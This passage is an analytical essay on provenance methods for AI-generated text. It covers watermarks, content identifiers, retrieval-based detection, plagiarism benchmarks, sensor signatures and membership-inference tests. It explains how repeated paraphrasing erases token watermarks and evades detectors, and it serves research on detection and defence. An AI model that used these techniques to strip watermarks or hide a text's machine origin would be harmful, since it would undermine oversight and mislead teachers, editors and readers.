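If all four conditions hold, a long enough series of changes produces what is in effect a random pick from all the good answers. The key had no influence on that pick, so the detector flags the result about as often as it flags unmarked text. The argument doesn't depend on the type of watermark, and the person removing it needs neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three schemes, including the green list, and erased all three watermarks with only a minor loss of quality.

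Any provider would insist on a low false positive rate, so the dispute is over the conditions that concern the person removing the mark. Judging quality is easy for a cover letter or a school essay. It is harder for a legal opinion or a medical answer, where someone who needed the model's help may not notice that a changed word has made the advice wrong. Zhang and colleagues reply that judging an answer takes less skill than writing one, and that weaker models can increasingly do the judging. Their reply is convincing for ordinary prose but less so for specialist work.

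Proofs and working code can be changed in far fewer small ways than prose without losing quality. This does little to protect a watermark in them, because the watermark is weak from the start.

The condition that small changes can lead from one good answer to any other is the hardest to check. Two good essays might make opposite arguments, and every version in between might be incoherent. Small changes could then improve or reword one essay without turning it into the other. They would still remove a watermark in the choice of words, but one in the choice of argument could survive. The three schemes in the experiment all mark individual tokens, so the experiment supports the theorem where the condition is most plausible and provides little evidence about semantic watermarks.

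The theorem also guarantees only *a* good answer to the prompt, which may differ in substance from the original. That is enough for a student who needs any decent essay on the causes of the First World War, but someone who wants to preserve the facts and reasoning of a particular answer has far fewer acceptable texts to move between. A watermark that depends on those facts and that reasoning is therefore harder to remove.

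The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a *weak* watermark, which has to withstand only specified kinds of change. OpenAI's synonym test measures that kind of resistance, and the EU's AI Act requires robustness only as far as it is technically feasible. Most people who edit a chatbot's answer aren't trying to remove a watermark, so the survival formula and the detection rates matter more for them than the impossibility proof does. The proof matters for people determined to hide an answer's origin, who can also use an equally good model without a watermark if they have one.

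## Whether a computed identifier survives paraphrase

Rewording damages an identifier built on runs of words for the same reason it damages a token watermark. Changing any word in a run breaks the run.

The effect on Jaccard similarity is easy to estimate. Suppose two versions of a text have n runs each and share a proportion s of them. They have sn runs in common and 2n − sn distinct runs between them, so

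J = s / (2 − s)

If someone replaces words at random, s follows the same formula as the share of watermark scores that survive. The table shows the formula's results for a 300-word answer, which has 296 five-word runs.

| Words replaced | Five-word runs that survive | Similarity, five-word runs | Similarity, three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 175 (59%) | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 70 (24%) | 0.13 | 0.27 |
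| 50% | 9 (3%) | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Seventy shared five-word runs are strong evidence of copying, even if the similarity is only 0.13, because unrelated texts have almost none in common. Watermark detection is much noisier, since about half the tokens in unmarked text are green by chance. A 400-token passage (about 300 words) with 65% green tokens has 60 more than expected by chance. If 24% of that signal survives editing, the surplus falls to about 14, while the count typically varies by about 10 through chance alone.

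The identifier has this advantage because somebody kept the original, or at least a list of its runs.

Two articles can also share runs when neither copied the other. If two reporters quote the same 40-word statement from the water board, their articles share 36 five-word runs. Software can skip text inside quotation marks, but official titles and stock phrases will still match.

A short code loses most of the advantage. Suppose a registry stores 64 bits for each article, one for each of 64 MinHash functions. Two unrelated articles agree on 32 bits on average. Two articles with a similarity of 0.13 agree on about 36, but about one unrelated pair in five would agree on at least that many. At a similarity of 0.42 the average is 45 bits, which roughly one unrelated pair in a thousand would reach. That rate is low enough for comparing two particular texts but too high for searching a large registry.

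Shorter runs of characters survive editing better. The ISCC's 13-character windows usually overlap three or four words. *HaloMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for stored embeddings, uses five-character windows and stores 64 MinHash values for the source text in a signed record as a defence against paraphrase. By the formula, this should work for light edits. But unrelated English texts share many five-character strings, so a heavily reworded copy would be hard to tell from an unrelated text.

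### Searching a provider's past answers

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built a paraphrasing model and tested whether a green-list watermark survived its paraphrasing. They compared the watermark with an alternative in which a provider stores every answer its model gives and searches those answers when somebody submits a text.

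The paraphraser DIPPER was trained on 6.3 million pairs of passages with the same meaning in different words, taken from different English translations of the same foreign novels. One setting controls how many words it changes, and another controls how much it reorders the text.

Krishna and colleagues ran the test on 300-token answers to questions. The store held 9,000 answers from three models to the same questions, and they searched it in two ways. *BM25*, a standard search engine formula, ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. P-SP, a neural network, compares embeddings. They set the threshold for each detector so that it flagged 1% of human answers to the same questions. The table shows the detection rates for answers from GPT2-XL, a small model from 2019.

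| Text submitted | Watermark | Search by words (BM25) | Search by meaning (P-SP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| About 60% of words changed | 71% | 98% | 89% |
| Words changed and text reordered | 56% | 95% | 75% |

The word search, BM25, did best against a paraphraser because it matches individual words and ignores their order. If 60% of the words change, 40% of them survive, but only about 1% of five-word runs do. The surviving words tend to include names and technical terms, which have no good substitutes. An embedding and a list of five-word runs each lose some of this evidence.

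Length matters less than it does for watermarks. In a search of two million stored texts, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when given only their first 20 words, but its detection rate began to level off at about 50 words. The EU Code allows providers to leave the resident's 120-word answer about lead tests unmarked, but the answer would be long enough for this kind of search.

The size of the store matters more. As it grows, human writing is more likely to resemble something in it, so the provider has to raise the threshold and misses more paraphrases. When Krishna and colleagues increased the store from one million to 15 million texts, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for passages in the style of Wikipedia. The drop was probably larger for Wikipedia because encyclopedia entries resemble each other more than novels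 do.

A provider that gives a billion answers a day would produce 15 million in about 22 minutes, so the result is weak evidence of how well the search would work on a store that covers months. Krishna and colleagues suggest narrowing the search by date. A teacher, for example, could search only the answers from the weeks when students were working on an essay.

The comparison is also out of date, because it used small models and a single early watermark, and today's models can reword text more freely than DIPPER. The most durable finding is that single words survive paraphrase far better than runs of words. It doesn't transfer easily to registries of short codes, because BM25 searches the words themselves, and a provider that kept only a 64-bit code for each answer would have no words to search.

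### Rewording a text five times

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues replied by running DIPPER repeatedly on its own output. They stored 1,000 AI-written news passages of about 300 tokens and mixed them with 1,000 human ones. The search still found almost all the AI passages after one round of paraphrasing, but its accuracy fell below 60% after five.

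Sadasivan and colleagues report that repeated paraphrasing cut the green-list watermark's detection rate from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a 1% false positive rate. This is hard to compare with the search's 60% accuracy, which may include correct verdicts on the human passages, in which case the search caught only about a fifth of the AI passages.

The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) gives two possible explanations for matching software failing to recognize a text after five rounds of rewording. The rewording may have changed the meaning so much that it is no longer the same text, or the meaning may be intact and the software may have missed the match.

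Sadasivan and colleagues' own checks suggest that paraphrasing preserved most of the main facts, but that a large minority of passages drifted from the originals. Human raters gave 70% of the paraphrases four or five points out of five for preserving content after the first round, and 61% after the fifth. A question-answering model answered 95.5% of questions correctly from the paraphrased passages, compared with 97% from the originals. The raters saw text from a different model than the one in the search test, so these results don't show whether the passages the search missed were the ones that had drifted.

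### Reworded scientific papers

More recent evidence comes from PAN, a long-running series of text-analysis competitions. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe et al., 2025) describes how the organisers paired scientific papers on similar subjects, had language models paraphrase paragraphs from one paper, and inserted the results into the other. Competitors had to find the inserted text. Some prompts asked only for a paraphrase, while others asked the model to reuse as little of the original wording as possible.

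A 2012 method that looks for shared runs of words found 8% of the copied text. The best embedding method found 82%, but only 58% of the text it flagged was copied. Matching runs of words fails because language models rewrite far more thoroughly than someone who swaps a quarter of the words.

The same competition showed that a similarity threshold tuned on one collection can work poorly on another. Competitors tuned their software on the new papers, and the organisers then ran it on a test set from 2012. One team's program found 57% of the copied text in the new papers but only 3% in the 2012 set, while the old run-matching method found 35% and was almost never wrong. A general registry would hold news, poems, manuals and scientific papers, so a single threshold is unlikely to suit all of them.

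The 2026 competition was closer to a registry search because competitors no longer knew which paper to compare. The organisers told language models to write 200 new papers, each by merging and paraphrasing two to four existing ones (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*). Competitors had to find the sources among 100,000 papers.

| Method | Sources in the top ten results | Sources in the top hundred |
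|---|---|---|
| Numbers that appear in both papers | 17% | 22% |
| Embeddings | 45% | 73% |
| BM25 | 58% | 78% |
| Winning entry | 85% | 96% |

The winning team combined BM25 with embeddings and searched for each sentence separately. Searching by single sentences worked better than using any longer passage the team tried, probably because different parts of a merged paper come from different sources. This is another reason, besides the aggregator's long page, to store a separate code for each passage. ISCC's experimental semantic software can return a code for each chunk of a text.

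The organisers included the numbers test because language models tend to treat numbers as facts and keep them unchanged when they paraphrase. But many papers share common numbers, so the numbers alone were not enough to identify the source.

These results may overstate how well the methods would work in a registry, because every paper in the competition had sources in the collection and software only had to rank them highly. A registry also has to recognise when a text has no source in its collection, and the ranking scores don't measure that.

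Greiner-Petter and colleagues also created a less controlled set of 543 papers by giving a model three sources at once and letting it decide what to use. In this set, BM25 placed 55% of the sources in the top ten, embeddings placed 53%, and the best entry placed 80%. For some papers, no method found any source. The organisers didn't use this set for the main ranking because they couldn't say whether every paper still contained enough of its sources to count as plagiarism.

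### Codes for meaning

BM25 can match only names and numbers between a text and its translation, so finding the Spanish version of the water board story requires an identifier based on meaning. A semantic identifier turns an embedding into bits, much like AliMark, a sentence-level watermark by Li and colleagues. But AliMark has to discard drafts until the bits match a secret string, whereas an identifier records the bits of the finished text and so adds no computation to generation.

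Krishna and colleagues reported an average P-SP similarity of 0.76 between two human translations of the same paragraph, and 0.09 between random paragraphs from the same book. If these scores are the cosines of the angles between embeddings, 256-bit SimHash codes would differ at roughly 58 positions for the two translations and 121 for the random paragraphs. Chance would typically shift each count by seven or eight, so the two averages would be easy to tell apart, although individual pairs vary more than this.

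That test is easier than a real search, because random paragraphs in a novel describe different events. A harder test would compare a reworded news story with an independent report of the same event. ISCC's description of its semantic software gives no match rates or false positive rates. A registry would need both rates for each pair of languages to choose a cut-off.

Texts with similar meanings can have similar embeddings even when neither was copied from the other. In the 2025 PAN competition, some papers contained no copied text, but a language model had rewritten some of their own paragraphs. Two of the embedding methods that the organisers tested flagged these original paragraphs more often than real copies, one of them twice as often. The organisers had deliberately paired papers on similar subjects, and the embeddings apparently reflected subject more than copying. This isn't inevitable,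 since the competitors' programs flagged original paragraphs less often than copied ones.

### Two reports of one meeting

Two reporters who attend the same water board meeting and write separately about the same decision, figures and objections from residents can produce articles with similar semantic codes. Better software would make the codes more similar, and a perfect semantic identifier would make them identical.

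Two versions of a long article about the minister's resignation, one with "Monday" and the other with "Tuesday", are the opposite case because they have a common origin but contain different claims. A similarity hash would match them, and a semantic code probably would too, since changing one day hardly affects the embedding of a 95-word chunk.

So two texts can have a common origin without a common meaning, and vice versa. Better neural networks won't remove this difficulty, because the two reporters' articles do mean the same thing.

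Watermarks don't have this problem, because a human account of the same meeting scores no higher than other unmarked text, however many people have written about the subject. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formula for the false positive rate of a search of stored answers, though one exists for watermarks, so the search threshold has to be set by testing on the particular collection.

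A close match in meaning is stronger evidence of copying for some kinds of text than for others. If a personal essay about a childhood illness has a close match, copying is the likely explanation. But newspapers often cover the same events independently. Suppose a semantic search for a reporter's article returns ten stories, of which two are rewordings and eight are other newspapers' own coverage. The search has worked as designed, but if the reporter treated each match as a copy, eight of the ten accusations would be false.

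"Same content" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different kind of identifier.

| What is the same | Suitable identifier | Two independent reports | Monday and Tuesday versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words | Exact hash of normalised text | No match | No match |
| The expression | Similarity hash, or passage-by-passage comparison | Little or no match | Match |
| The claims | Comparison of individual statements | Match | Match except for the day |

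An identifier that matches exact wording suits someone who needs to know whether a text has changed at all. An editor checking a quotation or a court checking a document should want a reworded version to fail to match.

*Expression* includes phrasing and the choice and order of details. This sense matters most to the reporter, because an aggregator that rewords the article sentence by sentence has taken something that an independent reporter would not have produced. Similarly, copyright law generally protects the way an author expresses facts but not the facts themselves.

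Similarity hashes recognise expression well while much of the wording survives. After a thorough paraphrase, software has to look for other traces, such as a series of sentences with matching meanings in the same order. That pattern suggests copying because two reporters at one meeting would probably report the same decision but choose different openings, quotations and background. After the 2025 competition, Greiner-Petter and colleagues wrote that they expect plagiarism detection to depend increasingly on similarities in structure and reasoning as language models get better at disguising the wording.

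Matching *claims* suits a fact-checker who wants to find everyone repeating a statement, whoever made it first. Semantic codes only approximate this, because each one summarises a whole passage and may stay the same when a date in it changes. A claim-based identifier has to represent each statement separately.

### Identifying individual claims

Software might be able to give paraphrases the same identifier by using methods from two recent proposals designed for other purposes. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which is about proving who owns a model, uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation that turns a sentence into a graph of concepts and the relations between them. "The board skipped the tests" and "The tests were skipped by the board" should produce the same graph, which records that the board did the skipping and the tests were what it skipped. The software then gives the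 parts of the graph standard names, so that identical graphs are stored as identical data.

Software could use such graphs as identifiers by computing an exact hash of each sentence's graph and comparing two articles by the number of hashes they share. But *The Shape of Ownership* also replaces names and numbers with general categories so that one template can fit many sentences. A claim identifier would have to keep the names and numbers, or "skipped the tests for three years" and "skipped the tests for two years" would get the same code. The identifier would also depend on the program that draws the graphs, because the exact hash would change completely if the program interpreted one paraphrase slightly differently.

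*SemTrace* (2026), a method for tracing whether a language model has had access to a protected document, tests claims directly. Each bit of its signature has two factual alternatives, and the detector checks which one a later text implies. For the minister's resignation, the detector would check whether the text implies Monday or Tuesday, however the sentence is worded. Each result refers to a specific statement, so a person can check it, unlike one bit of an embedding.

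Comparing claims still doesn't separate the two reporters, because accurate reports of the same meeting agree. Mistakes and unusual details are better evidence of copying. Suppose the reporter's article mistakenly says that the board skipped tests at 14 wells, when the minutes say 12. If the neighbourhood newsletter gives the correct number, its author could have read the minutes. If it says 14, the number almost certainly came from the article, directly or through model A. If one independent writer in 500 would make the same mistake and four out of five people who relied on the article would repeat it, finding 14 in the newsletter multiplies the odds that its author relied on the article by 400. Ten correct facts that everyone at the meeting heard would hardly change those odds.

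Identifiers that survive more rewording also miss more differences of this kind. *Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information* (2025) describes the choice between exact and perceptual hashes as a dilemma between sensitivity and robustness. For text, the detail an identifier discards may be the best evidence of where the text came from. A registry can therefore use a robust identifier to find candidates, but someone has to compare the texts themselves before concluding that one came from the other.

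## Which method covers human-made material

A generator watermark covers only text from models whose providers embed one. If a detector finds no mark in a newsletter post, a person may have written it, a model without a watermark may have written it, or somebody may have edited watermarked text until the mark was undetectable. Software can compute an identifier for any text, including text written by a person, but a lookup finds only what somebody has registered or stored. An empty result may mean the text is new, nobody registered it, or someone reworded it too heavily to match.

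A clean result from a detector changes the odds less than people might expect. Suppose people wrote 600 of 1,000 posts, watermarking models wrote 250 and other models wrote 150. If editing has left the detector able to find 60% of the marked posts, it flags 150 and leaves 850. People wrote about 71% of those, compared with 60% of the original thousand. Even if every model had a watermark, the figure would rise only to 79%, because edited posts would still get through. (The example ignores false positives.)

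The two methods also spread differently. A company can decide once to watermark every answer its models write, and Anthropic puts the number of signatories to the EU Code at around 190. A watermark can catch people who paste a popular chatbot's answer unchanged, but anyone who wants unmarked text can get it, and Kherraz (2025) sees nothing to stop people from hosting unmarked models themselves. Kherraz's position paper, *On-Device Watermarking*, goes too far when it argues that watermarks will be effectively useless unless the vast majority of providers and users adopt them. Registries grow one item at a time, although an institution can register old works in bulk without their creators' help, as CommonsDB's members do.

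### Six hard cases

The table assumes that the model's provider runs its detector, and that a registry holds the ISCC Text-Code of any human original.

| Text | Watermark detector | Registry lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Human article that a chatbot repeats word for word | Probably no mark | Match |
| Human essay that a model proofread | Probably no mark | Near match |
| Human text that a model translated | Mark | No match |
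| Paragraph that a model wrote from human notes | Mark, if long enough | No match |
| Text from an open-weight model | No mark | Match only if somebody registered that text |
| Book from 1950 | No mark | Match, allowing for scanning errors |

When a chatbot repeats an article, nearly every word is already determined, so a watermark can barely influence the text. If model A gives the correct next token a probability of 99.9% throughout the reporter's 800-word article, Aaronson's rule adds less than one point to the detector's total, while chance alone typically shifts that total by about 33 points. The lack of a detectable watermark would correctly reflect that the model didn't choose the words, but it wouldn't show whether the text came through a chatbot. The registry lookup would identify the article.

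Proofreading is less clear-cut, because the result depends on how much the model rewrites. A few corrections may leave no detectable mark, but Anthropic's help page warns that proofread, translated, summarised or converted material can carry one even if the ideas, text or data came from someone else. For example, a student might ask a model to edit an 800-token essay, with a watermark that favours half the vocabulary, called the green tokens. If the model changes 20 tokens and every new one is green, the surplus of green tokens is 10, which is less than the usual chance variation of 14. If the student asks for smoother prose and the model freely chooses half the tokens, 65% of them green, the surplus is 60 and the z-score is 4.2. A teacher who treated that mark as proof that the model wrote the essay would be wrong.

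The combined results are most misleading for translations. Claude's translations carry its watermark, but the standard Text-Code can't match them to the original, so the Spanish version of the water board story would look like AI text with no known source. A paragraph that model A writes from the reporter's notes has the same problem, because the notes were never public. Neither method could distinguish that paragraph, which is based on three years of missing test records, from one that model A invented in response to a one-line prompt.

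An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. No provider keeps a copy of the answers when people run the model themselves. In the big chatbots, the software that picks each token adds the watermark, but people running their own model control that software and can leave the watermark out. If they do, both methods give the same results for the text as for an unregistered essay by a person.

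A lookup for the 1950 book has to tolerate scanning errors. Suppose the text-recognition software misreads one character in a hundred in each of two scans. About 77% of the ISCC's 13-character windows would be correct in both, for a similarity of 0.63, and the two 64-bit codes would agree on about 52 bits. Only about one unrelated pair in four million would agree on that many. A match that leads to a library's dated catalogue entry is also excellent evidence of human authorship, because no language model could have written a book in 1950.

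### Adding a watermark to human writing

A publisher can watermark a person's text by having a language model reword it and embed the mark in the new wording, which is the modern form of post-hoc watermarking. Because the publisher holds the key, the mark points to the publisher and not to an AI company. If each customer receives a differently marked copy, a leaked copy reveals which customer it came from. Identifiers can't do this because identical copies always have identical identifiers. The mark may also help to show that somebody trained a model on the text.

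The most thorough test is *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), a Meta study by Fernandez, Sander and colleagues. Using several watermarking schemes, they instructed open-weight models of many sizes to reword novels, Wikipedia articles and computer code while preserving the meaning, style and structure. To check false positives, they tried 50 keys for each setup, chose one that behaved as theory predicts on unmarked text, and confirmed the rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

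For their main comparison, Fernandez and colleagues used 100 passages of about 200 tokens from Dickens. Aaronson's rule gave the best balance of quality and detectability under ordinary sampling. In a chatbot, the rule has the drawback of always giving the same answer to the same prompt, but this hardly matters when software rewords each text once. Large models preserved meaning better but left weaker marks, because they concentrated probability on fewer words. The team discarded any rewording more than 25% longer or shorter than the original, and reported a setting if at least 70% of its passages passed this filter. The quality scores therefore leave out some of the worst failures.

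The watermark was strong in ordinary prose. Fernandez and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to reword Wikipedia passages into versions of 400 to 600 tokens. At a standard sampling temperature of 1.0, only about one in 6,500 unmarked passages would score as high as the median English passage, whose similarity to the original, measured by another neural network, was 0.954 out of 1. Raising the temperature to 1.2 reduced that rate to one in 140 million and lowered the similarity only to 0.946. In Russian, the same change lowered similarity from 0.888 to 0.836, although the similarity measure may be less accurate outside English.

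Code is a harder test of quality, because a reworded program either passes its tests or fails them. The table shows results for short Python functions under Aaronson's rule, at a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

| Rewording model | Temperature | Programs that still worked | Working programs with a detectable mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.0 | 92% | 3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 1.2 | 89% | 11% |
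| 8 billion parameters | 1.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 70 billion parameters | 1.0 | 92% | 0% |
| 70 billion parameters | 1.4 | 90% | 0% |

Even in the setting that made marks easiest to detect, only about a fifth of all the programs both worked and carried a detectable mark. The functions were short, averaging 80 tokens in one collection and 180 in the other, so longer programs might do better. Fernandez and colleagues print one function whose reworded version has new variable names and still works. About one unmarked function in 300 would score as high as that version.

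The obvious objection to post-hoc watermarking is that it replaces the author's words, whereas a distortion-free watermark in a chatbot's answer has no original wording to corrupt. Fernandez and colleagues print a passage from *A Christmas Carol* in which Scrooge tells the Ghost, "There's more of gravy than of grave about you". The watermarked version changes this to "more of gristle than of flesh", which loses the pun, and omits a crumb of cheese from his list of things that might have upset his stomach. The passage still scored 0.904 for similarity, and about one unmarked passage in 59,000 would reach its watermark score.

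Fernandez and colleagues consider that this version keeps the original tone, structure and factual content. It does keep the events of the scene, but few readers of Dickens would accept it, and its high similarity score suggests that the automated measure misses much of what matters in literature. The researchers acknowledge that such measures cannot fully capture human perception, and they ran no human evaluation. Another problem is that rewording shortens the text. Excerpts of 4,000 tokens came out 30% shorter on average when a model reworded them in one pass, and 14% shorter when it worked in chunks of 500 tokens, though the researchers tested only five excerpts of each length.

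How much the rewording matters depends on the text. The maker of a product manual might not mind a reworded sentence if the instructions remain correct. The reporter's article contains quotations, figures and an accusation against named officials, so the newspaper would have to check every line again. The published version would also be a language model's prose, which a style classifier could justifiably flag as machine-written. Only copies released after the rewording would carry the mark, so copies of the 1950 book already on library shelves would remain unmarked.

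Software can add an invisible watermark to a finished photograph by slightly adjusting its pixel values, without changing what the picture shows. This choice therefore doesn't arise for photographs.

### Signatures from the camera

Another approach for photographs is to authenticate the genuine ones. Kherraz argues that real pictures and recordings all begin at a physical sensor, so a chip next to the sensor could sign the data as it arrives. Regulators would then deal with a modest number of hardware manufacturers, concentrated in a few countries, instead of every AI model in the world.

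Apple built something close to this into the iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026. Gregory (2026) describes the process in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* He has spent more than a decade building verified-capture tools at the human rights organisation WITNESS, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

1. Each sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. Apple certifies the matching public key.
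2. The photographer switches to a special mode, in which the sensor signs the raw data, along with the earliest time at which the picture could have been taken.
3. The phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom and exposure, and the phone soon adds a latest possible time. The signed bundle stays on the phone as a kind of digital negative.
4. If the photographer chooses to "develop" the negative, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make a viewable picture, and sign the result.

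The photographer can edit the ordinary photo freely, and the reference image still shows anything the edits removed. This addresses one difficulty Kherraz raises, that even a harmless crop breaks a signature on the original data.

Privacy is a second difficulty. If every camera signs with its own key, someone could collect pictures signed with the same key and work out who took them, which could endanger a journalist. If many cameras share a key, hacking one casts doubt on pictures from all of them. Kherraz suggests giving each chip several keys to choose from at random. Apple instead puts the same company signature on every developed image and keeps the sensor's own signature in the negative, though the photographer then has to trust Apple's servers.

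A sensor's signature proves that light fell on the sensor, but not that the scene was real, because someone can photograph a screen showing an AI-generated picture. Developers raised this problem as soon as Apple published its design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple runs a private fraud check on the raw data, but Gregory notes that its white paper doesn't specify whether this check looks for photographed screens. Sony's software can verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a display, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. As of December 2026, the service covers still images but not video.

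Nikon had a more basic failure. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign images fraudulently. Nikon then paused the service and revoked every certificate it had issued, according to the same article. Some checking websites kept accepting the false images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Revocation protects people only if their checking software looks for it.

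Text, unlike a photograph, isn't captured by a sensor that could sign it. A keyboard could sign each keystroke, but somebody could still type out a chatbot's answer from another window, which is like photographing a screen. Kherraz accepts this and recommends that watermarking researchers concentrate on text, where his own proposal can't help.

### Human-created, AI-assisted, AI-generated

Without a sensor, evidence about how somebody wrote a text has to come from a person. The Fair AI Attribution framework (FAIA), which Liccium developed with Leiden University and the GO FAIR Foundation, gives that person a standard vocabulary. DW Innovation describes three labels, which are Human-Created Content, AI-Assisted Content and AI-Generated Content. Further codes record whether the AI's role was co-creation, contribution, enhancement, refinement, transformation or analysis. The author can also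 name the model. The software ties the declaration to the text's ISCC, adds a signature and timestamp, and publishes it in a registry, which is still a proof of concept.

This can record distinctions that the other methods miss. DW Innovation gives the example of a journalist who uses AI to transcribe an interview and then writes the article unaided. An author could declare the Spanish version of the water board story as a human article that an AI transformed, which is much more accurate than a watermark alone. The paragraph from notes is harder to label because honest reporters could disagree about it. One who thinks of writing as choosing words would call it AI-generated, while one who thinks the work lies in finding the facts would call it AI-assisted.

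C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), published in July, describes labels that separate what a device captured, what a person edited, what AI enhanced and what AI generated. A credential can also record the degree of human oversight and which paragraphs of a document AI changed. DW Innovation's claim that C2PA's signed metadata lacks a structured vocabulary for AI involvement is therefore out of date. The remaining difference is where the label is kept. Text copied out of a signed PDF loses its credential, but anyone can recompute the ISCC of the copied words and find the FAIA declaration, provided the wording hasn't changed much.

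### What stops a false declaration

Nothing in the file or the code prevents a false label. The identifier links a label to a text and the signature links it to a signer, but neither verifies how the text was written. C2PA's labels have the same limit, since they are statements by whoever signs the credential. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* describes a similar scheme, the AI Attribution Toolkit, which is essentially a questionnaire that authors fill in about their own work.

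*Article 50 Needs a Verifiable "Who"*, a post on a European Commission forum, proposes that people sign their work with a key held in their own device. It treats AI-made content as entirely valid if an accountable person signs it. Such a signature shows who is accountable for a text but gives little information about how they produced it.

A newspaper that signs "human-created" articles with a certificate in its own name risks its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit, if somebody shows that they came from a chatbot. A website that can close and reopen under another name risks much less. DW Innovation hopes that AI developers will use the labels to favour human writing in their training data, but if developers pay more for such writing, sellers will have a motive to label everything as human-created.

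A watermark can expose some false claims of human authorship. If a provider's detector finds its mark in an article labelled human-created, then either the label is wrong or somebody put the text through a model later. The detector needs a strict threshold, because in a registry of a million honestly labelled articles, a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 10,000, while a rate of one in a million would flag about one. Whole articles are long enough for the stricter test. An unedited 800-word article with 65% green tokens would average a z-score of 9.8, well above the roughly 4.8 needed for a one-in-a-million rate.

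Checking for a watermark catches people who paste text from a watermarked chatbot without changing much. It would miss someone who uses an open-weight model or rewords the answer thoroughly. For those texts, a registry would have to ask for the evidence an editor asks for, such as notes, drafts and the names of people interviewed. A chatbot can invent notes and drafts in seconds, but interviews are harder to fake because the registry can contact the people named.

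## Showing that a model was trained on particular material

If the reporter had access to model A's final training set, they could use content identifiers to search it for exact and near copies of the article, though this might miss a thorough paraphrase. A match would be direct evidence that model A was trained on the article, so the reporter would not have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

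Matching a content identifier requires access to the training set, which most developers keep private. No one can compute an identifier from the finished model either, because training adjusts the weights a little for each batch of text and leaves no separate copy of any article in them.

Identifiers become useful again if the model reproduces the article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, treat such *extraction* as sound evidence, because a model would almost certainly not produce a long passage it had never learned from. The output should be long, say 50 tokens, and hard to predict. The prompt should be short or random-looking, so that the model can't copy from it. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits against AI developers have relied on such evidence. If the chatbot could not search the web during the test, a match would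 show that the model learned the words from some copy, perhaps the aggregator's. A failed attempt would tell the reporter little, since models reproduce only a small part of their training text word for word.

### Why membership tests are weak evidence

Most membership tests use a model's *loss* on a text, a number that is low when the model gives the text a high probability. Training on a text lowers the loss. The earliest tests flagged every text whose loss fell below a fixed threshold, but this also flags routine prose that any model would predict easily. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a better test, which measures how much more likely the observed loss would be if the model had trained on the text than if it hadn't. A publisher that checks thousands of articles needs a false positive rate of 0.1% or less, and the paper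 also argues that researchers should judge tests by how many training texts they find at rates that low. Most earlier tests did badly there.

Tests also often mistake a similar text, such as the rival's follow-up to the water board story, for one the model was trained on. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes an investigator who presents a membership test in court, and a defendant who discredits it by showing how often it flags similar items that the model wasn't trained on.

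Zhang and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would also apply to any future membership test. The false positive rate for the reporter's article is the share of models trained *without* the article that the test would flag. Measuring it requires models built the same way as model A, from the same data minus the article. Outsiders don't know what the data was, and retraining a large model would be too expensive. Researchers have tried three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find fault with each.

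The most common substitute is to run the test on articles published after the developer stopped collecting data, since the model can't have trained on those. But newer articles describe newer events, so a model may give an older article a lower loss simply because other training data covered the same period.

A second approach compares articles published just before and just after the cut-off date. This removes most of the difference in subject, but the test then covers only a few weeks of articles. Stated cut-off dates can also be wrong. And if the developer copied a newspaper's site a year before the cut-off, none of the tested articles would be in the training set, even if the developer trained on every article it copied.

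The third approach compares the published article with the author's unpublished drafts. This comparison can mislead because other texts quote and discuss the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained on the web without the books would still give a lower loss to the version with Harry Potter, because it would have learned the name from reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia entries. A model could likewise give a lower loss to the published water board story than to an earlier draft because other sites had quoted the story.

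*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. Its method can be added to existing membership tests and guarantees a limit on the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of mistakes among the texts a test flags. This is useful to someone who checks thousands of records and can tolerate a few mistakes, but less useful in a dispute over one article. The guarantee also depends on evidence of how a model treats texts outside its training set, which Zhang and colleagues consider unreliable for commercial models.

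Membership tests are also likely to miss material that a model was trained on. Liu and colleagues note that further training can dilute or mask the traces these tests look for. A membership test can therefore give a publisher a reason to ask questions, but neither a positive nor a negative result is strong enough to decide a case against a large commercial developer.

### Radioactivity

With watermarked text, a tester can work out how a model that never learned from the text would behave, even without access to one. The key is a random secret, so that model should not systematically favour the tokens that the key favours. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) defines the *null hypothesis* of watermark detection, the assumption that a test is meant to disprove, as the content and the key being independent. To test a model instead of a text, the tester replaces the content with the model's predictions.

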